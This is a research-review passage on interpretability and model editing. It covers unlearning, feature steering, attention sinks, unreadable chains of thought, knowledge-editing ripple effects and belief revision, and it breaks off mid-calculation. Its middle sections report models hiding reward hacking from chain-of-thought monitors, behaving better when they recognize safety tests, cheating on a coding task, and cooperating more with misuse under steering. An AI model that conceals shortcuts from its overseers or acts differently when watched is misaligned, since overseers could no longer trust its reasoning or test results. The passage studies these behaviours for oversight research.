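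Lee and colleagues had already found that existing methods of choosing a location did no better than choosing at random. One of these methods, MemFlex, from *To Forget or Not?* (2024), selects regions where the gradient (the change that training would make to each weight) is large for the forget set and points in a different direction from the gradient for the retain set. On Llama, random regions scored 0.529, and the three methods tested scored between 0.491 and 0.525. Random regions were further ahead on OLMo2. Lee and colleagues had to adapt MemFlex and one of the other methods to work on value vectors, which may have put those two at a disadvantage.

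Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, reached a more favorable conclusion by choosing layers according to their role. When a model processes an athlete's name, some MLP layers look up the athlete's sport, and later parts extract it and turn it into an answer. To find the lookup layers, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the sport from each layer's activations, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose rapidly. They expected that causal tracing, which scores parts by their effect on the final answer, would favor the extraction parts, and that editing those would leave the stored fact in place.

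The researchers edited three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They compared edits to the lookup locations, locations chosen by causal tracing, and random locations, all with equal numbers of parameters. When the question changed from sentence completion to multiple choice, the lookup edits beat all the others by more than 40% at producing the new answer. The researchers also retrained each edited model on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the original information after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20% after lookup edits.

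After the tracing-guided edits, probes on the early layers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly, which is further evidence that the edits had left the facts in place. But editing the lookup layers did not have an advantage in every test. When Guo and colleagues changed every athlete in a sport to a golfer, most locations did about equally well. In a separate test on assorted facts, retraining recovered almost nothing whichever location was edited, so the evidence that location affects recovery comes from one task.

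**Private details in assigned weights.** In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) taught models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters the email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details update only its own random 5% of the trainable weights. Ordinary text could update all the weights, which preserved the models' general abilities. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models failed to memorize enough.

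Boglioni and colleagues then used each unlearning method to remove three of the groups, and measured how precisely it changed the weights that stored what the model had learned about those people. Their precision score is the probability that a random weight inside the target region shows more sign of targeted change than a random weight outside it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. AlphaEdit is based on ROME. OracleGrad is a simple algorithm that they supplied with the location of the target weights.

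| Method | Forgotten details still reproduced | Retained details reproduced | Change on easy science questions | Location precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0 points | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | −6 points | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | −18 points | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | +2 points | 0.915 |

These results are for email addresses in the smaller model, and the two middle columns of percentages are based on matching tokens. SimNPO removed most of the target information, although it changed weights almost indiscriminately. OracleGrad removed more and did less damage. Its precision is unsurprising because the researchers confined it to the right weights.

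Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on other people's details and prompted it repeatedly for the details it was supposed to have forgotten. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many. But for phone and license numbers, SimNPO and OracleGrad resisted this attack equally well.

Boglioni and colleagues did not run OracleGrad's algorithm on a random region of the same size, a comparison that was central to Lee and colleagues' design. OracleGrad may have done better because it changed the right weights, because it changed fewer of them, or because its algorithm differs from SimNPO's.

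The studies may disagree because they used different tests. Lee and colleagues scored what the models could still answer immediately after unlearning, but did not retrain them to see whether the forgotten answers came back. In the other two studies, location appeared to matter most in that retraining test. Perhaps edits to many parts of a model can suppress an answer, but only some of those edits remove the stored information. Consistent with this, *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) found that existing unlearning methods barely altered the vectors that encode a concept, whereas deleting those vectors removed the knowledge and made it harder to extract through attacks.

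The studies also differed in where the knowledge was. Lee and colleagues distributed it randomly across the MLPs, so a random region had much the same mix of layers as the true one. Guo and colleagues studied facts that the models had learned in ordinary training, and targeted layers with a particular function. Retraining Lee and colleagues' two kinds of unlearned model would help settle which difference matters.

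Tracing can still suggest places to test. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports on unlearning people's identities in a model that handles images and text. Changing the MLP layers with the highest tracing effects made the model forget much about the target while keeping most of its other knowledge. Changing random or low-ranked MLP layers made it forget the target only when its retention of other knowledge collapsed. Attention layers also had a strong tracing peak, so a developer who relied on tracing alone might have edited them, but changing them barely reduced the model's knowledge of the target.

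Even a correctly identified location may hold knowledge worth keeping alongside the knowledge to be removed. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) found that this overlap increased the collateral damage from unlearning.

### Deleting a feature and amplifying it

An obvious way to test whether a single sparse feature is involved in a behavior is to ablate it, or delete its contribution, and see whether the behavior disappears. Danilov and colleagues argue that this often understates what the feature does. An autoencoder can split one concept across several latents, so deleting one leaves the others in place. They assumed two or three latents per concept, based on measurements of other autoencoders. The model also keeps the same information at several tokens, so if a behavior is removed at one position, the model can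 rebuild it at another. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed a behavior they already knew it was involved in.

They therefore steered with each feature by adding or subtracting its direction at twice the feature's highest activation in their data. Redundant copies do not hide the effect of adding a strong signal. Amplifying certain features made the model's prose more vivid and literary, while suppressing the same features could make the model drop its character and talk like an assistant, a connection that the features' labels would not suggest.

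Steering has the opposite weakness, because a large enough push in almost any direction will change the output. Danilov and colleagues tested 50 random directions at each of three layers, and 40% to 72% had effects consistent enough to pass the same check as real features. Most of these effects were incoherent across different kinds of prompt, and none made a character behave like the assistant, which supports the claim that some real features are specific to the assistant. Still, a visible steering effect alone is weak evidence about what a feature normally does, just as an unsuccessful ablation is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature.

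A trait may also be easiest to detect at one layer and easiest to change at another. In one exploratory experiment on a chat model, a probe detected sycophancy best at layer 21, but much of the attention that mattered for the behavior was in layers 12 to 16. The estimated gap of about six layers is rough, because it comes from one model and one random seed, and because the MLP at layer 18 mattered at least as much as any of those attention layers. Still, a developer who steers at the layer where a probe works best may be intervening too late in the model. Developers need a separate test to find out whether the model needs the behavior at all.

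### Letting a judge decide which features are irrelevant

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced SHIFT, a method that lets a person repair a classifier by reading its features. In the paper's example, researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset in which gender also predicts the profession. The classifier learns to rely on gender, and SHIFT is meant to remove that reliance.

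1. Rank the sparse features by how much they affect the classifier's answer.
2. Have a person inspect the most influential features and mark those irrelevant to the profession.
3. Set the marked features to zero.
4. Test the classifier on a balanced set of biographies, where gender no longer predicts the profession.

Some of the influential features respond to medical or academic terms, and others to "he" or to women's names. A person might keep the medical ones and, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes, remove the detectors of feminine pronouns. The data show which features affect the answer, but the person decides that gender should not affect it. The procedure works only if people can tell what the features represent. *Sparse Feature Circuits* could not readily apply it to ordinary neurons because their activation patterns were too hard to interpret.

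In a later version, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the person who chooses the features with an LLM judge that picks out those unrelated to the profession. It also tries a version without a judge, which trains a probe to predict gender and removes the features that contribute most to the prediction. The judge might keep a feature that responds to maternity wards because it is relevant to nursing, while the second version might remove it if it helps predict gender.

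*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) relies on measured results instead. It ranks features by how much they contribute to gender-based answers, tries removing between 1 and 200 of them, and uses the number that gives the best profession accuracy. Using an autoencoder specialized for rarer concepts rather than a general-purpose one raised accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5% in the group of biographies that the classifier handled worst. If the autoencoder has not separated an unwanted feature from useful ones, neither a person nor an algorithm can remove it without affecting them.

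Nobody has to read the features in this version, but someone still has to provide gender labels and decide that gender should not affect the answer. The more recent CircuitLasso, from *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), needs fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT, but people still pick out the gender features by hand.

In concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from 2025, researchers make a similar judgment while a model is still learning. They look for directions in the activations that represent unwanted concepts, choose which to suppress, and fine-tune the model with those directions removed, so that it has to learn the task without relying on them. The training examples can stay the same, so the method suits a developer who can recognize an unwanted concept in the activations but has no data that would teach the model to avoid it.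 If the developer suppresses a concept that the task needs, the model will have to learn the task without it.

**Keeping factual gender.** Removing all information about gender does little harm when a model only has to name a profession, but it would be a serious defect in a translation model. In "The doctor said she was late", the pronoun indicates that the doctor is a woman, and many languages require the translation to show this. A model that assumes a doctor is a man when the text doesn't specify gender is relying on a stereotype. Deleting the parts of the model that detect gendered pronouns could weaken that assumption, but it would also remove the evidence that should override it.

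In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) present 2DAMA, a method that alters a model to rely less on gender stereotypes while preserving the gender information that a text supplies. They report that it reduced gender bias in English and stereotyping in translation while keeping the factual cues. Few people would dispute that words such as "mother" and "king" carry factual information about gender. It is harder to say what a model should do with the accurate statistic that most nurses are women. That statistic belongs in an answer about the workforce but would be a poor reason to call a particular nurse "she".

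## Testing whether a suspect behavior is needed

A developer can find out whether a model depends on a suspect behavior by removing it and measuring what else gets worse. But almost any interference with a model's internals can do some damage, so the developer also needs a control, usually a random change of equal size. Let S be the model's score on some other ability, such as arithmetic:

dependence = S(after the random change) − S(after the removal)

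Suppose arithmetic accuracy falls from 80% to 60% after the removal, but only to 78% after the random change. Then 18 points of the 20-point drop come from arithmetic's dependence on the removed behavior, and the other two come from disturbing the model at all.

A control can match the size of an edit in several ways. A developer who sets four activations to zero might zero four others as a control, or make random changes as large as the four deleted values. Someone who steers against a direction can steer against random directions of the same length, much as researchers who study editing add random noise as large as the edit. Two changes of the same length can still reduce the model's general ability by different amounts, so a stricter control would match that reduction too.

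The test can miss a real dependence because models often hold the same information in several places. If other components compensate for the removal, the score will hardly change. Danilov and colleagues used this redundancy to explain why deleting one sparse feature rarely changed a behavior. The test can also exaggerate a dependence, because a deletion may give later layers activations unlike any in training, and those layers may fail for that reason alone. Replacing an activation with its average value instead of zero reduces this problem.

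Even a dependence that passes these checks has been established only for the one trained model tested. If that model had been trained without the behavior from the start, it might have learned another way to perform the same function.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

Each layer has several attention heads. Each head divides its attention among the tokens in shares that add up to 100%, even when no earlier token is useful. In many models, a large share goes to the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and the attention it receives looks wasted.

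In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) traced this behavior to a few very large activations. They examined LLaMA2-7B's activations for short sentences, about 40,000 at a time, and found that at most four were massive. The largest was about 2,000, compared with a typical value of 0.2. These massive activations occurred at the first token and at the first period or line break, and the model directed most of its attention to those tokens.

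Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear and let the later layers compute as usual. Average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, about what guessing would give. Zeroing an equal number of typical activations did no harm.

That control matches the number of deleted activations but not their size, and deleting 2,000 is a much bigger disturbance than deleting 0.2. In a more informative test, the researchers replaced each massive activation with its average over 100 passages of text, and accuracy was 68.94%, almost exactly the original figure. Accuracy therefore depends on having large values in those positions but very little on how they vary from one text to another, so they work like the constant b in the layer formula Wh + b.

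*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) strengthened the case that attention sinks depend on massive activations. When it removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in LLaMA3 8B, the massive activations disappeared and no attention sinks formed at any layer.

A developer might conclude that language models cannot do without sinks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, trained models that do. Their team at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, added a gate to the output of each attention head:

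Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the head's output, X is the activation at the current token, and W is a set of learned weights. The function σ turns each result into a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A gate value near 0 reduces the head's output to almost nothing, so spare attention no longer has to go somewhere harmless.

The researchers trained several versions of a 15-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

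| Version | Attention on the first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 | 58.79% |
| Gate on the head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 | 60.82% |
| Gate on the information entering the head | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 | 59.17% |
| Output gate that cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 | 60.05% |

The output gate nearly eliminated the sink, and the model improved. Extra parameters explain little of the improvement, since a version with one gate value per head added only 1.6 million parameters and reached a perplexity of 5.792.

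Gating the information that enters the head removed most of the massive activations but left a substantial sink, so Qiu and colleagues conclude that sinks do not require massive activations. This result and the experiment on LLaMA3 can both be right, though they seem to conflict. LLaMA3 had learned to produce its sinks with massive activations and had no substitute when they were deleted, but a model trained with a gate can learn to produce sinks another way.

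The better scores do not prove that sinks were harmful. The gate that cannot go below 0.5 left the sink almost intact and still produced about half the improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the gate's nonlinearity, which lets attention compute a wider range of functions. On a test of long documents, smaller models with and without the gate scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens, the longest text they had trained on. When the researchers extended both models to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.82 and the ordinary one 31.65. They guess that the ordinary model's sinks adapt badly to the extension, but they offer no rigorous explanation.

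Deleting massive activations would ruin LLaMA2, but someone designing a new model can do without them. Sun and colleagues had already found that models trained with explicit bias terms in their attention do not develop them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) loosened the rigid pattern at the tokens that carry massive activations, without changing the architecture, and reports better performance on several tasks.

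### Unreadable passages in written reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and some of it makes no sense to a human reader. OpenAI's o3 produced phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The reasoning of newer models can also be hard to follow, though less severely. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Mythos 5's reasoning text is somewhat denser than earlier models' and contains more jargon.

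Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, note that chains of thought matter not only to human readers but also when one model monitors another or a smaller model learns from a larger one. A developer might therefore want to train the unreadable passages away, but this would harm the model's performance if it uses those passages to reach its answers.

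A 2025 paper by Arun Jose argued that models get some use out of unreadable text, because their accuracy fell when they had to rely on the readable parts alone. But when Jose generated 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, readability had very little correlation with correctness overall. More readable attempts did better on some questions and worse on others.

These results are compatible because an unreadable passage could contribute to one answer even though a readable passage would have worked equally well. Cutting passages out of a finished chain of thought removes whatever the model had worked out there and leaves a broken text that it would not normally have written. Generating new attempts shows whether the model does just as well when it happens to write clearly.

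The DeepSeek-R1 data had a more basic problem. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran Jose's test with the same code but a different company hosting the model. R1 attempted each of 100 difficult science questions three times, and GPT-4o scored how unreadable the reasoning was.

| Host | Average unreadability | Attempts scoring 7 or more | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
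| Targon (Jose's run) | 4.31 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita (the rerun) | 2.28 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partially correct. On the questions where Targon's reasoning was least readable, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Targon was most likely running the model badly, which damaged both its prose and its answers. Both hosts appear to have used the same degree of numerical compression, so compression alone does not explain the gap.

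Jose accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated the R1 results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions. But Jose pointed out that unreadable reasoning might still help a model more than no reasoning, even if readable reasoning would help most. The rerun did not test this. Testing it would require deleting the unreadable passages, deleting equally long readable passages as a control, and comparing how much accuracy falls in each case.

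Such a test would also require a reliable way to identify unreadable text. Jose had received feedback that the LLM judge gave worse scores to some reasoning that was merely hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar limitations of LLM judges and difficulty reproducing the behavior in open models.

A commenter on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* suggests that o3's language drifted because nothing in training rewarded it for writing like a person. The commenter doubts that the strange wording is more efficient than English, since repeating the same word several times in a row would serve little purpose. That is a sensible argument about the repetitions, but it applies less to the unusual words between them. None of this shows that o3 could lose its odd phrases without losing accuracy, but the evidence that R1 needs unreadable text is now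 weak.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

Models that learn by trial and error sometimes score well without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. When a model discusses such a shortcut in its chain of thought, penalizing the discussion may look like a fix.

Google estimated the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning by analyzing a small existing run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

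During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the beginning to 36.4% by the end. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

The share of silent hacks explains only part of the 61%. If the number of hacks rose by about 26%, the number the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth. The model probably also wrote less about each hack, or used words that the count did not include. This estimate is rough because the 26% is a rise in signs of hacking, not in confirmed cases.

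Google also had a comparable run in which the model's thoughts were no longer visible to the training process, and talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This control suits the question better than a random change would, and it is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning suppressed the talk. It doesn't establish that the pressure caused the 26% rise in signs of hacking, since a model may find more shortcuts as training continues even without that pressure.

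A removal test that scored only the model's solutions would have shown that the model didn't need the open discussion, at least for many of these shortcuts. The people supervising the model needed that discussion more than the model did. Longer and more complicated shortcuts might be harder to take without writing the plan down. If so, pressure against open discussion could prevent some of them, but it would also hide the rest.

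Avoiding direct training on the chain of thought may not be enough to keep it informative. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training on outputs alone can also make it less informative. A model that learns to make its answers look safe may start making its reasoning look safe too. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces both. The level of hacking talk stayed steady in Google's comparison run, which suggests that this does not always happen.

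### Suppressing a model's recognition that it is in a test

Capable models often recognize safety tests, and OpenAI reports that this has already influenced some test results. This looks like a serious fault, since a model that behaves well because it recognizes a test gives false reassurance about how it will behave elsewhere.

Steering has suppressed a model's recognition of evaluations in at least one case where researchers knew what to expect. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* trained a model to recognize evaluations and to add type hints, a kind of label in Python code, only during them. Adding a steering vector to the model's activations made it act as if it were in ordinary use, even during an evaluation. Nobody deliberately trains a commercial model to behave differently when it recognizes a test, so researchers have to find out whether it does.

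Anthropic looked for it in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and reported the results in the model's system card. Researchers computed three directions from contrasting prompts: an agent that recognizes a test versus one that does not, monitored versus unmonitored outputs, and an agent that behaves differently when observed versus one that does not. They put the model through simulated situations while steering against each direction, at roughly the highest strength that kept the output normal, and graded its conduct.

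As a control, they steered with directions from similarly built sentence pairs unrelated to alignment, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

Steering against any of the three directions reduced how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test, and moderately increased misaligned behavior. Cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model increased the most. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The control directions had smaller or statistically insignificant effects. Even with its recognition of tests suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

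The model may behave somewhat better because it recognizes a test, in which case ordinary audits slightly overstate how well it will behave in use. Alternatively, the steering may also have weakened its suspicion of users. In one audit, the model declined a user's request to buy weapons-grade uranium on a darknet market. Anthropic's tool for translating activations into text described the situation as a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". If the model represents tests and manipulation in similar ways, suppressing one may suppress the other. The model would then cooperate more with misuse even if recognizing a test had never influenced its behavior.

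The results fit this second interpretation fairly well. A model that was behaving well for its examiners should also have had reason to hide power-seeking and self-preservation, yet those barely changed. The sentences about trains don't help decide between the interpretations, because they control for the disturbance but not for suspicion. A more useful control would be a direction that represents distrust of a user in conversations that don't resemble tests.

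Several smaller studies also suggest that there are different kinds of test recognition. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined what Qwen3-32B wrote when it suspected a test. When the model thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries. Suppressing both kinds of suspicion together could therefore make a model more or less compliant, depending on which kind was more common.

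*Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* steered Qwen3.6-27B toward treating its answers as graded by a machine and away from treating them as evaluated by a human, which made the model less aligned. The post suggests that the model may have learned a separate, reward-hacking persona for automatically graded tasks. One commenter thinks it may instead associate the word "human" with honesty and cooperation, so steering away from "human" weakens those traits. Under either explanation, the steering changed more than the model's belief about who does the grading.

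The effect of test recognition also varies between versions of a model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a coding task saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Claude Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. These results come from one task, and peralice calls them very tentative. Still, what Anthropic found in an early Mythos Preview may not hold for its successors.

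*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports more recent figures from Anthropic's judge, which found that recognizing a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema criticizes the system card for giving little or no estimate of whether Mythos 5.2 behaves better or worse as a result, or by how much.

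A developer can steer a model to suppress test recognition during an audit and leave the released model unchanged. This gives a second estimate of the model's conduct. There may be little test recognition to remove in ordinary use. Anthropic found signs of it in 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns in audits, but in only seven of about 2,700 turns in its employees' coding sessions.

### Computational, behavioral and oversight dependence

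LLaMA2's dependence on massive activations is computational, because its other calculations fail without them. Broad tests of ability quickly reveal this kind of dependence. A developer can then leave the component alone or replace it with something that does the same job, as the activations' average values did in LLaMA2.

A dependence is behavioral if suppressing the suspect behavior weakens another behavior that people want. Mythos Preview's refusal to help with misuse may depend in this way on whatever the steering suppressed. MMLU could easily miss this kind of loss, as it could after a repair for flattery.

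Oversight depends on a behavior when people use it to find out what the model is doing. Removing such a behavior may leave the model's scores unchanged or raise them, just as a model's rewards can stay the same or rise when it hacks them without saying so. To detect the loss of oversight, a developer has to compare how many known faults a monitor catches before and after the removal.

The same behavior can both help and hinder oversight. When a model recognizes a test, the results may be less trustworthy, but any remarks it makes about suspecting a test show auditors that their scenario is unconvincing. Anthropic's steering also reduced those remarks.

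## Which other facts should change when one fact is edited

Facts depend on one another, so when one is edited, some others should usually change too. When Lionel Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, his league and country of residence also changed, but his birthplace stayed the same. An edit that changes only his team will leave the model giving contradictory answers, and an edit that also changes his birthplace will make a correct fact wrong.

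In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) define the ripple effect of an edit as the other facts that the model must add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. They want editing methods to make these changes. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) instead define the ripple effect as a side effect that editing methods should eliminate completely.

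Cohen and colleagues are concerned with facts that should change with the edit, such as Messi's league. Wang and colleagues are mostly concerned with unrelated facts that change anyway because the model represents them similarly to the edited fact. They report that even the best existing method severely affected 16.51% of unrelated facts. A good edit would address both concerns by updating the league and leaving the unrelated facts unchanged.

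Their remedies can still conflict. Wang and colleagues propose a method called SIR, which finds the facts that changed most after an edit and retrains the model on them. It takes the correct answers from a knowledge graph, a database of subjects, relations and objects. If the graph still lists Messi in the French league, SIR could reverse a change that Cohen and colleagues would require. To prevent this, someone has to update the graph first or list the exceptions.

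### Six checks on one edit

Cohen and colleagues built the RippleEdits benchmark around six criteria. They illustrate all six with an invented edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince, because the relation holds in both directions |
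| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | The answer now includes Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | The answer now includes Carminowe, because Prince founded the label |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | The answer now includes Carminowe, because this is Prince's full name |
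| Preservation | Which other siblings does Prince have? | Tyka Nelson is still his sibling |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

The first four criteria test for changes that ought to happen, and the last two for changes that ought not to.

Even for this simple edit, people could disagree about which other facts should change. Cohen and colleagues generated test questions from logical rules, including one that siblings have the same mother. That rule would change Prince's mother to Carminowe's, but the relation specificity check requires Prince's mother to stay the same. One could avoid the conflict by changing Carminowe's mother instead or by making the two men half-brothers, but the edit doesn't specify which.

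RippleEdits contains 4,000 edits, with an average of about 19 to 27 questions per edit. It covers only facts within two steps of the edit. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it does not test whether editing the capital of France also changes the model's answer about the population of Poland.

When Cohen and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-J in 2023, the model passed only 53.8% of the logical generalization tests for randomly chosen entities and 5.5% for popular ones. They suggest that popular entities are harder because more facts depend on them. On the original LLaMA model, leaving the weights alone and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact, scored 29 points higher than ROME on average.

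In a sample of 200 questions that LLaMA got wrong after a ROME edit, the model gave its old answer to only 20.5%. It gave no real answer to 45%, for example by calling the matter a mystery, and a wrong or irrelevant answer to the rest. The edits had usually changed the model's answers about related facts without making them correct.

### Questions that combine several facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests edited models on questions that require a chain of two to four facts. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. The model already has the second fact it needs, the name of Sunak's wife.

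Before editing, GPT-J correctly answered 40.5% of questions that require combining a chain of facts. After ROME edits, it could recall every fact in the chain in 84.6% of cases but answered only 7.4% of the questions correctly. Letting the model reason step by step raised its accuracy to 19.9%. Most of the failures came from not using the new fact, since the model could usually state it when asked directly.

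More recent methods do better, but a large gap remains. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B answered 85.8% of single-fact questions and 39.0% of multi-step questions after ROME edits. The paper's own method, MCircKE, raised these to 87.9% and 46.2%. With the much smaller GPT-2 Large, MCircKE reached 98.9% on MQuAKE's real-world updates but only 47.0% on its invented ones. The real updates are easier in some respects, because they all involve someone taking over a position, such as head of state, and each question depends on only one edit.

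*SUIT* (2025) reports results by criterion for 100 single edits about popular entities. AlphaEdit passed every test of subject aliasing and preservation, 21.0% of the logical generalization tests, and none of the compositionality II tests. The paper's new method, also called SUIT, passed 25.7% of the logical generalization tests and still none of the compositionality II tests. These editing methods probably attach the new fact to the subject's name, which does not appear in a phrase such as "the founder of Paisley Park Records".

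*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates the possible causes by testing the edited fact, the unedited fact and the combined question individually. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) extends this testing by deriving rules from a knowledge graph and using them to generate questions. Automatic rules make it easier to write more tests, but they do not guarantee that each question has one correct answer.

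### Why the correct answer is often undefined

One item in MQuAKE edits two facts, so that James Watt created the film *WALL-E* and the University of Glasgow has its headquarters in Beijing. The test question is where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. The expected answer is Beijing, because Watt worked for the university. But the edits don't specify which other facts about Watt should stay the same. If he made a film in 2008, perhaps he worked for Pixar, and the answer is Emeryville, California.

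Hase and colleagues' 2024 critique of model editing connects this difficulty to belief revision, the part of philosophy that studies how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. The classic theory is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It represents an agent's beliefs as a logical theory K and new information as a formula φ (*Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl*, 2025). Revision adds φ to K, and contraction removes a belief from K.

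AGM sets out rules that any rational revision must follow. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, puts several of them into words:

- The agent believes φ after the revision.
- The agent believes nothing beyond the old beliefs, φ and whatever follows from them together.
- The new beliefs are consistent, as long as φ could possibly be true.
- The result does not depend on how someone words φ.

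Under the theory, an agent should also lose as little information as possible. Suppose an agent believes that Messi plays for Paris and that nobody plays for two clubs at once, then learns that he plays for Miami. To stay consistent, the agent must give up one of the old beliefs. Most people would drop the first, but the rules above allow either choice. Philosophers have proposed many standards for choosing, but Hase and colleagues note that none is generally accepted.

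AGM also assumes that an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) calls a collection of beliefs that includes all its consequences a belief set, and distinguishes it from a belief base, which lists only what the agent holds explicitly. A language model is more like a belief base that lists many consequences separately. It may have learned Messi's league from sports reports without deducing it from his team, so changing the team does not automatically change the league.

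A new fact can be consistent with several possible worlds. Suppose a reliable source says that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to our own, but it is not obvious which of these is the most similar. Negative facts raise the same problem. Hase and colleagues ask where a model should say the British prime minister lives if the prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street.

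Two people with different background beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about whether all ravens are black. Suppose every raven seen so far was black. If only one object in the world remains unseen, learning that it is a green apple proves that all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain unseen, learning that one of them is a green apple provides almost no evidence. A surprising answer after an edit might therefore be a mistake, or it might follow reasonably from something else the model had learned. A tester would need to know the model's background beliefs to tell which, and Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier editing study that had checked them.

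A typical benchmark edit gives the Space Needle's location as London, without any context. A person who heard this would want to know who said it and whether the tower had moved. The source also matters for safety, because a developer may want a model to accept corrections from its maintainers but resist false claims from users. Existing tests do not distinguish between these cases.

Asking experts to label the right answers would not fully settle which other facts should change. If biologists discover a new vertebrate, they may reasonably disagree about the evidence that determines how likely it is to be venomous. Averaging their answers could produce a probability that none of them accepts. Some edits are so strange that nobody can work out their consequences. For example, if the moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought cheese back.

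### A Bayesian standard with numbers

AGM treats each belief as either held or not held. Bayesian theories give each belief a probability, so an edit can make another fact more likely without making it certain. Hase and colleagues adopt the Bayesian approach as their standard. The usual argument for this approach is that in betting and other prediction games, an agent who follows the rules of probability can systematically beat one who does not.

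Consider an invented person named Ana, whose birthplace a developer wants to change from Porto to Toronto. The probability of her native language depends on where she was born:

P(language) = Σ P(language | birthplace) · P(birthplace)

The sum runs over all the possible birthplaces. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these are the only two, and that English is the native language of 2% of people born in Porto and 70% of people born in Toronto. Before the edit, the model gives Porto a probability of 95%, so the probability that Ana's native language is English should be

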